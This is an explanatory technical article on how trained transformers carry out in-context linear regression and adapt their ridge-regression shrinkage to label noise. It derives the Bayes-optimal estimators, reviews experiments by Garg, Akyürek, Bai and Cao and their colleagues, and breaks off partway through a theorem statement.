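# How transformers adapt regression estimators to the noise level and task family they infer from context

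## Regression in context and why the noise level matters

In-context learning is prediction from examples in a model's input, without any change to the model's weights. Large language models made this ability famous. GPT-3, for example, could translate a new French word into English after seeing a few others with their translations. The ability is hard to study closely in language because nobody can write down the best possible answer or say how much of it the training text already contained. Regression is easier to study because a researcher can generate millions of small regression problems, train a transformer (the neural network design behind current language models) to solve them from examples, and compare its predictions with those of estimators that statisticians have understood for decades.

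The best estimator for a regression problem depends on facts that are not given with the examples, above all how noisy the labels are. A good predictor should fit the labels closely when they are almost exact, but give them less weight when they are noisy and stay closer to what it would have predicted without any data. A transformer that receives only the examples has to infer the noise level from the same few examples it uses to fit the function.

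### The experimental setting

The experiment that later work builds on comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Each training sequence belongs to one task, meaning one regression problem with its own hidden weight vector w of d entries. To build a sequence, they draw w from N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They draw the inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same distribution and compute each label as w·x. In the noisy version, each label also carries a random error:

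yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ,  εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The noise level is the standard deviation σ. All the examples in a sequence share one w and one σ. The transformer receives the context, the list of (x, y) pairs so far, and then a query input whose label it must predict without being given w or σ.

During training, the model makes such a prediction at every position in the sequence, so it predicts the first label from no pairs, the second from one pair, and so on. The loss is the squared error averaged over these positions. Because every training step uses new sequences and weight vectors, the model lowers the loss by learning a procedure that turns a context into a prediction, rather than by learning any particular w.

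Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with 9.5 million parameters from scratch, using no text, for 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each. They started with simpler functions and gradually made them harder, which greatly sped up training. Their main test had d = 20 and no noise. Twenty noiseless examples determine w exactly, so least squares has zero error from then on. The transformer's squared error, divided by d, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. Cruder methods, such as averaging the labels of the nearest inputs, did far worse.

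With fewer than 20 examples, the context determines only the projection of w onto the space that the inputs span. To see what the model did in this case, researchers held the context fixed and measured how the prediction changed as the query moved. The direction of steepest change lined up almost perfectly with the projected w. So the model was using nearly all the information about w in the context, at least in the noiseless case.

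The model cannot simply have stored the weight vectors from training. It saw 32 million of them, and the best match among these would still leave an error of about 0.2, while the model's error is less than 0.001 at 40 examples. The model did about as well when Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 distinct vectors, where the best match would leave an error near 0.5. It did so even though the predictor with the lowest average error for a finite pool is a weighted average of the stored vectors, known as dMMSE.

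### Attention and layers

A transformer turns its input into a list of vectors h₁, h₂, …, one for each position, and passes them through a stack of layers. Some experiments give x and y separate positions, while others put each (x, y) pair in a single position and have the model make only one prediction, at the end. In both setups, a layer usually has two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes an update for position i as a weighted sum over other positions j:

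Δhᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

The weight aᵢⱼ depends on the inner product of Q hᵢ and K hⱼ, where Q, K and V are matrices learned in training. In a standard transformer, softmax turns these inner products into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then adds the update to hᵢ, which keeps the earlier information. In GPT-style models j can only run up to i, so a single pass can produce a prediction after every pair without using later positions. The second part of the layer, called feed-forward, applies the same small nonlinear network to each position separately.

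*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) studies linear transformers, which have no feed-forward part and no softmax, so the weight aᵢⱼ is just the inner product.

Sums of this kind suit regression well. The textbook illustration in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses gradient descent, which improves an estimate of w by repeated small steps that reduce the squared error. Starting from w = 0, a single step with step size η gives

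w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction at a query x∗ is then (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x∗). This is a sum over the context in which each label gets a weight equal to an inner product with the query. A linear attention head can compute exactly that. Further layers can carry out further steps, so depth can play the part of computing time.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Write the N inputs of a context as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y. Least squares picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². When N is at least d and the inputs are in general position, the answer is

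ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

When N is smaller than d, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest one.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of w:

minimise Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,  which gives  ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The number λ is the regularization strength. At λ = 0 this is least squares again, and as λ grows the estimate shrinks towards zero.

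Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares coefficients more in directions where the inputs vary less. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s, which measures how much the inputs vary in that direction, it multiplies the coefficient by s/(s + λ). This factor is close to 1 when s is much larger than λ and falls toward 0 as s approaches 0. Shrinking more at small s is right because the noise variance of the least-squares coefficient is σ²/s, which grows as s gets smaller.

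Suppose d = 20, each entry of w has variance 1/20, and the noise level is 0.5. In a direction with eigenvalue s = 0.05, the least-squares coefficient has a noise variance of 0.25/0.05 = 5. This is a hundred times the variance of the quantity it estimates, so guessing zero would be more accurate on average. Very small eigenvalues are common when N is close to d, so noise increases the error of least squares most in that range.

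When there are many more examples than dimensions, XᵀX is close to N times the identity. Vladymyrov and colleagues point out that, for w ~ N(0, I), the best ridge estimate is then roughly the least-squares estimate times N/(N + σ²). Most of the adjustment to noise is therefore a single rescaling of the estimate, and this adjustment gets smaller as N grows.

### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

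For any prior over tasks, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the label given everything observed. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor. When the weights and noise are Gaussian and the noise level is known, it is ridge regression.

The derivation is short. Let each entry of w have prior variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

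p(w | X, y) ∝ exp(−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²)

Take the logarithm and multiply by −2σ². Up to a constant, the result is

‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²

This is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². It is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is at its peak. The posterior mean is therefore the ridge estimate ŵ. The noise on the new label has mean zero, so the best prediction at x∗ is x∗·ŵ.

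The penalty λ = σ²/τ² is the ratio of the label noise variance to the prior variance of the weights, so shrinkage should increase with label noise and decrease as the prior widens.

Papers in this area state the penalty in different but equivalent forms. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, keep the prior variance τ² general, so the penalty is σ²/τ². Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, set the prior variance to 1/d, so that w has a typical length of 1 in any dimension, and average the squared errors over the N examples where the others sum them. The first choice turns σ²/τ² into dσ², and the second divides it by N, so their penalty is dσ²/N.

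| Source | Prior on w | Squared errors | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladymyrov and colleagues | N(0, I) | summed | σ² |
| Akyürek and colleagues | N(0, τ²I) | summed | σ²/τ² |
| Bai and colleagues | N(0, I/d) | averaged over N | dσ²/N |

In the summed form, the penalty stays at dσ² as examples arrive, while XᵀX grows. The N in the last row therefore does not mean that the right estimator uses a different noise level as the number of examples increases.

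Using the wrong penalty λ increases the expected error, and the relative increase can be much larger when λ is too large than when it is too small. Consider a one-dimensional problem with prior variance 1 and two examples at x = 1, so that XᵀX = 2. If the true noise level is 0.5, the correct penalty of 0.25 gives an expected squared error in w of 0.111. A penalty of 0.01, which is correct for a noise level of 0.1, gives 0.124, about 11% worse. If the true noise level is 0.1, the correct penalty gives 0.0050, while a penalty of 0.25 gives 0.0163, more than three times as much. No single λ is right for both cases, so a predictor that faces several noise levels can reduce its error by inferring which one applies.

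### When the noise level is unknown

Suppose now that σ takes one of K values, σ₁ to σ_K, with prior probabilities π₁ to π_K. Each sequence has a single σ, which the predictor is not given. The Bayes-optimal prediction is still the posterior mean, but it now averages over noise levels as well as weight vectors.

If the noise level were σₖ, the best prediction would be the ridge prediction x∗·ŵₖ, with the penalty that suits σₖ. Averaging over the levels gives

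ŷ = Σₖ pₖ · (x∗·ŵₖ)

where pₖ is the posterior probability of σₖ given the context. To find pₖ, note that y = Xw + ε is a sum of two independent Gaussian terms. With w ~ N(0, I/d), the labels given the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance XXᵀ/d + σₖ²I. Bayes' rule then gives

pₖ ∝ πₖ · N(y; 0, XXᵀ/d + σₖ²I)

The second factor is the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed labels at noise level σₖ, averaged over w. A small σₖ makes scatter in the labels very improbable. A large σₖ makes scatter more probable but spreads the probability over many possible label vectors, so it gives a lower density than a small σₖ when the labels lie close to a linear function. Bai and colleagues derive the same weights by integrating over w directly. Their version contains a determinant that depends on all the inputs together, so a transformer would need a good deal of computation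 to produce these weights exactly.

A case small enough for hand calculation shows how this plays out. Let d = 1, with inputs x = (1, 1), labels y = (1.0, 0.6) and w ~ N(0, 1). The noise level is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal prior probability. Here XᵀX = 2 and Xᵀy = 1.6, so the two ridge estimates are

- for σ = 0.1: 1.6 / 2.01 = 0.796
- for σ = 0.5: 1.6 / 2.25 = 0.711

The marginal likelihoods are about 0.015 and 0.136, which gives posterior weights of about 0.10 and 0.90. The prediction at x = 1 is then 0.10 × 0.796 + 0.90 × 0.711, or about 0.72. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the gap of 0.4 between the two labels. They share the same input, so the gap is due entirely to noise, and a noise level of 0.1 would rarely produce one that wide.

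If the labels change to (0.82, 0.78), their sum is still 1.6, so both ridge estimates stay the same. But because the labels now nearly agree, the weights shift to about 0.83 for the low noise level and 0.17 for the high one, and the prediction rises to 0.78. Ridge regression with a fixed λ gives the same prediction for both sets of labels. The Bayes-optimal prediction is nonlinear in y, even though each ridge prediction is linear, because the weights also depend on y.

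The optimum is therefore, in general, a blend of estimators. In one dimension, some intermediate λ always reproduces the blend (about 0.22 in the first example). In higher dimensions, usually no single λ does, because the mixture of shrinkage factors differs between directions. The blend reduces to a single estimator only when the context makes the noise level clear and one weight approaches 1. Zhao likewise argues that when a context could come from several kinds of function, the best predictor weights them by posterior probability and specialises only once the evidence is clear. Bai and colleagues use the term in-context algorithm selection for one transformer behaving like different estimators on different contexts without being told which to use. The term is useful, but "selection" fits better once the evidence is clear than earlier, when the best predictor is still a blend.

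How quickly the context reveals the noise level depends mostly on whether N exceeds d. Once it does, the label vector has N − d directions that no linear function of the inputs can reach, and in those directions the labels contain only noise. For noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, the evidence from each such direction is again lopsided. Each direction multiplies the odds in favour of the true level by a geometric mean of about 32,000 if that level is 0.5, but only about 3 if it is 0.1. A predictor can therefore recognise high noise almost at once, but it needs several surplus examples to become confident that noise is low.

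Before N reaches d, there are no such directions, and a linear function can fit the labels perfectly whatever the noise. With d = 20 and Bai and colleagues' prior, a single label has a variance of about 1.01 at the low noise level and 1.25 at the high one, a difference too small to detect from one label. Yet the two ridge estimators already disagree after one example. If the same input appeared again, they would predict about 0.99 and 0.80 times its label. Blending the estimators therefore matters when the context is short, because choosing one would mean guessing the noise level.

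### Comparing a transformer with a known estimator

One of the two measurements that recur in these experiments is excess error, the transformer's average squared error minus that of a reference predictor on the same sequences. The subtraction is necessary because no predictor can foresee the noise in a new label, so even a perfect one has an average squared error of at least σ². Vladymyrov and colleagues leave the noise out of the query label, which changes every predictor's error by the same constant. Excess error can be negative when the reference is weak. Beating least squares on noisy data is ordinary for a transformer and does not show that it is optimal.

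The other measurement compares two predictors with each other instead of with the true labels. Akyürek and colleagues define the squared prediction difference between predictors A and B as the average of (A's prediction − B's prediction)² over random contexts and queries. They also fit a linear function to a predictor's outputs on many queries and compare the implied w with the w of a known estimator.

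When the reference is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the two measurements coincide. Write the transformer's error as

ŷ − y = (ŷ − ŷ_Bayes) + (ŷ_Bayes − y)

When we square this and average, the cross term vanishes because, given the context and the query, the first bracket is fixed and the second averages to zero, since ŷ_Bayes is the mean of y. The excess error therefore equals the average of (ŷ − ŷ_Bayes)². So an error close to the Bayes-optimal error is enough to show that a transformer makes nearly the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal predictor on typical contexts. The same inference fails for other reference predictors, because two predictors can have equal error and quite different outputs if neither is optimal.

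Both numbers are averages, though, and can make a transformer look better than it is. With many examples and modest noise, all sensible estimators converge on the true w, so a transformer that closely agrees with ridge regression there also closely agrees with least squares. The informative contexts are those where the candidate estimators disagree, which is why Akyürek and colleagues average over contexts with fewer examples than dimensions when they ask which regularization strength fits a transformer best. Contexts that are rare in the test distribution also barely affect the average, however badly the transformer handles them.

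Even if a transformer's predictions matched an estimator's exactly, we would not know how the transformer computed them, since many procedures compute the same function. For example, a program can fit ridge regression by inverting XᵀX + λI directly, updating the inverse one example at a time, or running gradient descent to convergence, and the predictions will match. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a step of the second or third method. They therefore treat how a trained model computes its predictions as a separate question from which estimator those predictions match, and they look for evidence of the computation in the model's hidden states.

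When noise levels are mixed, it is even harder to infer a transformer's mechanism from its outputs. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer by hand instead of training one. It splits the context in two, fits K ridge estimators on one part, measures their errors on the other, and outputs an average of those that scored close to the best. It never computes a marginal likelihood or a determinant. Yet its mean squared distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction falls with context length N at least as fast as (log K / N)^(1/3), up to further logarithmic factors, so with long enough contexts its outputs could not be distinguished from those of exact Bayesian averaging.

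## Transformers trained on a single noise distribution

The first evidence that a transformer shrinks its estimate by the right amount comes from models that were each trained on a single noise level. Akyürek and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers for 500,000 steps on sequences of 40 (x, y) pairs. They largely followed Garg and colleagues' training procedure but searched over model sizes. The best model had 16 layers, 4 attention heads and a hidden size of 512, which is the number of entries in each vector h. Inputs and weights came from N(0, I), and most experiments used d = 8.

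They compared the transformer with known estimators by squared prediction difference and by the average squared distance between the implied weight vectors, which they call implicit linear weight difference. The two measures are equal when inputs are drawn from N(0, I) and predictions are linear in the query. For such inputs, the measures can differ only to the extent that the transformer's predictions are nonlinear. These predictions are slightly nonlinear when the context has few examples and become closer to linear as it approaches d examples.

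### Noiseless labels

On noiseless data, the transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares. The squared difference, divided by d, stayed below 0.01 at almost every context length. The transformer's predictions were further from those of one step of gradient descent, one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates on one example at a time), ridge regression with λ = 0.1, and nearest neighbours.

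With fewer than eight examples, the transformer's predictions matched those of the shortest weight vector that fits the labels. The Bayesian account predicts this match, because the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior approaches that vector as σ goes to zero.

The match has limited precision. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues later found that transformers' mean squared error levels off at about 10⁻⁵ even when the examples determine w, while gradient descent reaches an error nine orders of magnitude lower.

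The match with least squares also depends on the inputs. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained models on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested them on inputs from the whole space. Least squares handles the new directions as well as the old ones, but the transformers failed. Garg and colleagues earlier ran roughly the reverse test, training on the whole space and testing on a 10-dimensional subspace, and their model did well, with an error of 0.0014 at 20 examples. So these models match least squares on inputs like those in training, but that does not mean they learned an algorithm that works on any input.

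### Noisy labels

Akyürek and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the labels and varied its standard deviation σ and the prior standard deviation τ of the weights. For each setting, they measured the distance from the transformer to each of five ridge estimators, averaged over contexts with fewer than eight examples. The table gives these distances, divided by d, in units of 10⁻⁵, with the smallest in each row in bold.

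| σ | τ | Best λ (σ²/τ²) | To λ = 0 | To λ = 1/16 | To λ = 1/9 | To λ = 1/4 | To λ = 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **1.25** | 11.0 | 34.9 | 169 | 483 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1/16 | 13.4 | **3.29** | 9.65 | 86.4 | 309 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/9 | 39.6 | 11.2 | **3.86** | 43.9 | 221 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 | 151 | 82.4 | 45.0 | **3.30** | 75.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4/9 | 413 | 292 | 215 | 68.1 | **6.10** |

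In every row the closest estimator is the one with the Bayes-optimal penalty, and the runner-up is 3 to 14 times as far away. The last three rows have the same label noise and differ only in the spread of the weights, yet the best-fitting penalty rises fourfold, in line with the formula σ²/τ². A model that had only learned to shrink more when labels are noisy would not produce this pattern.

The evidence is weaker at low noise. At σ = 0.25 the transformer is only about four times as far from plain least squares as from the correct ridge estimator, compared with nearly 70 times in the last row. The comparison also covers only five penalties, so we can estimate the transformer's effective penalty only to within the spacing between them.

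### Depth also changes the estimator

A transformer can shrink its estimate for reasons that have nothing to do with noise. Akyürek and colleagues trained models of different depths on noiseless data, where the best penalty is zero, and compared each with the same kinds of reference estimator:

- With 1 layer, the closest match was a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor in absolute terms.
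- With 2 to 4 layers, the closest match was ridge regression.
- With 8 or more layers, it was least squares.

They saw a similar progression when they varied the hidden size on 16-dimensional problems. Ridge-like behaviour began at a hidden size of about 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16. Both are smaller than the hidden size their hand-built construction for ridge regression needs, which grows with d². A single attention head was enough for the model to match least squares more closely than ridge regression with λ = 0.1 at every dimension they tried, up to 20.

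The ridge-like stage may arise because stopping gradient descent early also shrinks the estimate. Starting from zero, k steps of size η recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ of the least-squares coefficient along a direction with eigenvalue s. Like the ridge factor s/(s + λ), this shrinks the estimate most where s is small. A shallow model with too few layers to converge could therefore look like ridge regression without applying any penalty. This is only a guess, and *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that claims about learned algorithms in simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers.

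Using problems with d = 4, Akyürek and colleagues froze a trained model and trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from its hidden states. The vector Xᵀy became recoverable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which a least-squares program would compute them. Probes did much worse on a control model that had no need to learn from context because it was trained with the same w in every sequence. Two-layer probes did better than linear ones, so the model stores these quantities less directly than the hand-built constructions do. This is decent evidence that the model computes something like a regression estimate in stages, but it does not show which algorithm the model uses, since both ridge regression and gradient descent use Xᵀy. The researchers did not probe for an estimate of the noise level.

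To show that a transformer responds to noise, an experiment must find that the ridge penalty changes with the noise level while the model's size is held fixed. Given the depth result, predictions that resemble ridge regression are not enough evidence on their own.

### Adaptation by training and adaptation by context

The table of noisy results passes that test, but only across separately trained models. Each was trained with one value of σ and one of τ, so it could learn its penalty as a single constant for every context length. This is adaptation by training, in which gradient descent on the model's weights, over millions of sequences, finds the right amount of shrinkage. Adaptation by context would mean that a single model with fixed weights shrinks more on a noisy context than on a clean one.

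These experiments do not show the model adapting to the noise level in context, and there is good reason not to expect it to. When every training sequence has the same σ, the Bayes-optimal predictor uses one fixed penalty, even if the labels in a particular context happen to look unusually clean. Re-estimating σ for each context would add error to the model's predictions and raise its training loss, so training on one noise level works against learning to infer the noise.

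To test a model at a noise level it was not trained on, Garg and colleagues gave their noiseless model, with d = 20, contexts whose labels had added noise with σ = 1. The best estimator is then ridge regression with λ = 1, but the model closely tracked least squares except when the number of examples was near 20. It also reproduced the peak in the error of least squares near N = d, a pattern known as double descent.

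The error at the peak can be very large. For inputs from N(0, I) and N > d + 1, the expected squared error of least squares on the noiseless target is σ²d/(N − d − 1). Here that is about 1.05 with 40 examples but 20 with 22 examples, which is no better than always predicting zero. Ridge regression with the right penalty has no such peak, because its expected error never rises as examples are added. Past 20 examples the noise was detectable from the labels, but the model did not switch to the estimator suited to it. Garg and colleagues remark that nobody could expect it to, because it trained only on noiseless data.

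This evidence comes from one model at one noise level, and the model started from zero noise, where a penalty has no use. It is still the most direct evidence here, and it suggests that adaptation happens through training.

### Beyond Gaussian data and noise

Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in the more recent *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*. They replace the Gaussian distributions of the weights, inputs and noise with others, and conclude that transformers adapt their estimator to the distribution they encounter in the context. Their main models have 12 layers and train for 500,000 steps. They compare the transformers with least squares, ridge regression and ℓ1 regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors and so gives outliers less influence. They solve the ℓ1 problem with two numerical methods. They report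 the comparisons as error curves, without numerical margins.

The transformer still did about as well as least squares when the inputs were drawn from a skewed gamma distribution or were correlated from one example to the next.

Changing the weight distribution had a larger effect. When each weight came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the transformer clearly beat every baseline at short and moderate context lengths. This is probably because the baselines pull their estimates towards zero when data are scarce, but these weights are all positive. Before seeing any examples, a predictor that guesses 1 for every weight has half the expected squared error of one that guesses 0. The advantage was smaller for the symmetric Laplace distribution and absent for weights spread evenly over a sphere. The last result is expected in theory because, when labels are noiseless and the weights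 have no preferred direction, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is already the Bayes-optimal estimate.

The noise experiments bear most directly on the question:

| Noise distribution | Mean | Transformer compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, p = 0.25 | 0.25 | slightly lower error at every context length |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | lower once N slightly exceeds d |
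| Gamma, shape 2, scale 1 | 2 | clearly lower at every length |
| Poisson, rate 1 | 1 | modestly lower from about 10 examples |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 0 | clearly lower |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0 | about the same |

The results in the first four rows are less impressive than they look because these noise distributions, as Cao and colleagues define them, have positive means, while every baseline predicts ŵ·x with no constant term. A transformer trained on gamma noise can learn to add a constant to every prediction, and the baselines cannot. The gains tend to grow with the mean, for example as the Poisson rate goes from 0.5 to 3, but the variance grows too, so this pattern doesn't establish that the constant explains the gains. Adding an intercept to the baselines would show whether it does.

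The paper also wrongly describes ℓ1 regression as the maximum-likelihood estimator for Bernoulli and exponential noise. Exponential errors are never negative, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of a single constant is the smallest label, whereas ℓ1 regression gives the median. A transformer that beats ℓ1 regression therefore does not necessarily beat the best classical method for that noise.

The Student-t result is the most convincing. The distribution is symmetric around zero but produces extreme outliers, and at ν = 2 its variance is infinite. The transformer improved with more examples, whereas least squares and ridge regression did not. ℓ1 regression improved somewhat, but only with one of the two solvers. Both solvers minimise the same objective, so the other may not have reached the minimum, in which case the ℓ1 curves may understate how well the method can perform. At ν = 3, where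 the variance is finite, the transformer's advantage disappeared, though these models trained for only 200,000 steps. Cao and colleagues interpret this as classical estimators becoming efficient again. But with ample data, the best estimator at ν = 3 has half the squared estimation error of least squares, so there was still room for improvement.

It is also unclear which loss the models were trained on in the noise experiments, because the paper gives it as absolute error in one place and squared error in others. The choice matters because the best prediction is the posterior median under absolute error and the posterior mean under squared error. With Student-t noise at ν = 2, the expected squared error on a noisy label is infinite for any predictor.

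Each comparison uses one noise distribution with fixed parameters. Cao and colleagues do not describe training on a mixture of distributions or report testing a model on a noise distribution other than the one it was trained on. Their conclusion that the model infers the distribution from the context therefore does not follow. A model trained only on gamma noise does not need to infer from the context that the noise is gamma, and its advantage over a general-purpose estimator comes from adaptation by training, as in Akyürek and colleagues' grid.

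To predict well, the Student-t models have to infer from the context which labels are probably outliers and give them less weight, because a Student-t error is equivalent to a Gaussian error whose variance is drawn separately for each label. The resulting estimate is nonlinear in the labels, unlike that of ridge regression with a fixed penalty. But the distribution of those variances is the same in every sequence, so the model can learn it in training. Inferring a noise level for the whole context helps only when all the labels in a sequence share one variance and that variance changes between sequences, as in mixed-noise training.

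## One transformer for several noise levels

Bai and colleagues tested whether one model can adjust its shrinkage to the context by training a transformer on sequences with different noise levels and evaluating it at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The model had to infer the noise level from the examples. At both levels, its error was close to that of ridge regression with the right penalty for that level. Models trained at only one of the two levels did well at that level but worse at the other.

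### The experiment

The problems have 20 dimensions, with inputs drawn from N(0, I) and weights from N(0, I/d). Bai and colleagues used two architectures. The first is an encoder with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and a hidden size of 64, in which every position can attend to every other. It sees 20 examples, then makes a single prediction. Instead of softmax, its attention sets negative inner products to zero and divides by the sequence length, because the paper's theorems concern this kind of attention. The second is a GPT-2-style decoder that follows Garg and colleagues' design and predicts after every example, up to 40.

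Both trained for 300,000 steps, with 64 new sequences per noise level at each step. The mixed-noise model therefore trained on about 19 million sequences at each level, as many as a single-noise model trained on in total.

The paper is inconsistent about which noise levels were in the training mixture. One passage lists four (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), while the description of the decoder mentions two. The appendix on training gives the number of sequences per level but not the levels. The decoder probably trained on two levels, and the encoder may have trained on either two or four. A model trained on two only needs to switch between two amounts of shrinkage, while a model trained on four also has to tell 0.1 from 0.25, which is harder. In both cases the test levels were in the training mixture, so the experiment does not show whether the model would find the right penalty for a level it had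 never seen.

### How much the right penalty matters

Bai and colleagues report their errors only as plots. Random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of XᵀX for random inputs, gives approximate values for comparison. The table shows the expected squared error of ridge regression on a new noisy label. When the loss is summed over examples, the right penalties are dσ² = 0.2 and 5. "Wrong" means the right penalty for the other noise level.

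| Examples | σ = 0.1, right penalty | σ = 0.1, wrong penalty | σ = 0.5, right penalty | σ = 0.5, wrong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The choice of penalty affects the error most in absolute terms at 20 examples, where N equals d. With the wrong penalty, ridge regression at σ = 0.5 does worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.25. Bai and colleagues' plot for 20 examples is consistent with these values, with axes running from about 0.10 to 0.30 for σ = 0.1 and from about 0.6 to 1.4 for σ = 0.5. The mixed-noise transformer approaches the lowest possible error at both noise levels.

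No single penalty can do that. A penalty of 1, for example, gives errors of about 0.15 and 0.81. Bai and colleagues computed the errors for 20 fixed penalties between the two optima, and none matched the transformer at both noise levels. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the transformer adapts to noise. All the contexts have the same length, so a model could not get this result by varying its penalty with the number of examples alone. Since ridge regression with the right penalty is Bayes-optimal at each level, a model with nearly the same error must make nearly the same predictions. The transformer therefore behaves like a different ridge estimator at each noise level.

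The single-noise models strengthen this conclusion. They have the same architecture and were trained as much on their own noise level, so the difference comes from the training mixture. They also confirm that a model trained on one noise level keeps the penalty suited to that level, here for two levels above zero.

A small but consistent gap between the transformer's error and the optimal error would be hard to see in the plots. Each error is an average over 6,400 test sequences, so its standard error is roughly 2% if the prediction errors are close to Gaussian.

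The appendix lists the ridge baselines' penalties as 0.005 and 0.125 in averaged form, which is correct for 40 examples, but 20 examples require 0.01 and 0.25. Using the listed values at 20 examples would halve the penalty and make the baselines about 5% too weak. This does not appear to have happened, because a halved penalty would give the low-noise ridge estimator an error near 2.0 at σ = 0.5, well beyond the end of the plots' axis.

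### What it costs not to know the noise level

The ridge estimators in this comparison have an advantage because each uses the true σ, while the transformer has to infer it. Bai and colleagues report that the decoder still matches them at every context length. It can do so because not knowing σ adds little error in this problem.

With few examples, the noise level is hard to infer, but misjudging it adds little error. Ten examples multiply the odds in favour of the true level by a geometric mean of only about 2 when the noise is high and 1.5 when it is low. At that length, even the wrong penalty raises the error by only 10 to 12%, and a blend of the two estimators raises it by less.

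After 20 examples the penalty matters a great deal, and the noise level is usually clear by then. The odds in favour of the true level have grown by a factor of about 30 when noise is low and tens of millions when it is high. A linear function can still fit 20 labels perfectly, but the noise is detectable because fitting noisy labels usually requires a weight vector much longer than the prior makes plausible.

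So the match at short lengths is only weak evidence that the model infers the noise. Nearly all the evidence comes from contexts with about 20 or more examples.

### Post-ICL validation step by step

Bai and colleagues also prove that a transformer can adapt in this way. Their hand-built transformer, which splits the context to choose among ridge estimators, copies a standard statistical method. They call it post-ICL validation, since the check on held-out examples comes after in-context learning (ICL). It has four steps:

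1. Each position in the input carries a marker: 1 for an example to fit, −1 for a held-out example and 0 for the query.
2. The transformer runs K ridge regressions on the n fitting examples, one for each candidate penalty λₖ. Each starts from w = 0 and repeats the gradient step w ← w − η[(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ + λₖw]. Each layer carries out one step. The K regressions run side by side in separate heads.
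3. The transformer uses each of the K estimators to predict the held-out labels and averages the squared errors.
4. It outputs a weighted average of the estimators whose held-out error is within a small margin of the best.

Three layers are enough for the last two steps. This kind of transformer computes a continuous function of its input, so it cannot switch abruptly from one estimator to another when their scores cross. It instead outputs an average of the estimators with near-best scores and can shift weight between them gradually.

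The construction works for any set of candidate estimators because it compares them by held-out error, whereas the exact Bayes-optimal weights need a different formula for every problem. For instance, Bai and colleagues use the same mechanism to choose between different nonlinear functions that link w·x to the label.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorems 16, 17 and 23 of the 2023 preprint describe this construction. They are numbered 11, 12 and K.4 in the conference version.

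By Theorem 16, a transformer with O(log(1/ε)) layers and O(K) heads can output a weight vector within ε of a weighted average of the near-best ridge estimators. The number of layers grows only logarithmically in 1/ε because gradient descent on a ridge objective reduces its error by a constant factor at every step. The theorem covers only contexts in which the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N lie within fixed bounds, and the number of layers also depends on those bounds.

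Theorem 17 is about accuracy when each sequence has one of K noise levels. For large enough N and d, a transformer with O(log N) layers and O(K) heads has an expected loss of at most

Bayes risk + O((log K/N)^(1/3))

where the loss is half the squared error and the Bayes risk is the expected loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The proof in fact gives more than this average, since the transformer approaches the best possible loss at every one of the K levels.

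A rough calculation shows where the exponent of 1/3 can come from. Suppose the transformer holds out v of the N examples. Fitting on fewer examples adds an error of about v/N, and choosing between K estimators on v examples adds about √(log K/v). The sum is within a constant factor of its minimum when the two errors are equal, at v ≈ N^(2/3)(log K)^(1/3). Each error is then about (log K/N)^(1/3).

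This guarantee is much too loose to explain the measured fit. At K = 2 and N = 20, the rate is about 0.33 before constants. In the same units, always predicting zero has an excess loss of about 0.37, and ridge regression with a fixed penalty of 1 has about 0.05. If the constant is near 1, this ridge regression would easily satisfy the bound even though it ignores the noise level. The rate falls to 0.05 only at about 5,500 examples. The theorem does show that the gap vanishes as contexts grow, even when the number of dimensions grows in proportion, but the experiment is far from that limit.

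Theorems 16 and 17 only say that suitable weights exist. Theorem 23 goes a step further and considers a transformer fitted to n training sequences. It says that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the expected loss exceeds the Bayes risk by at most

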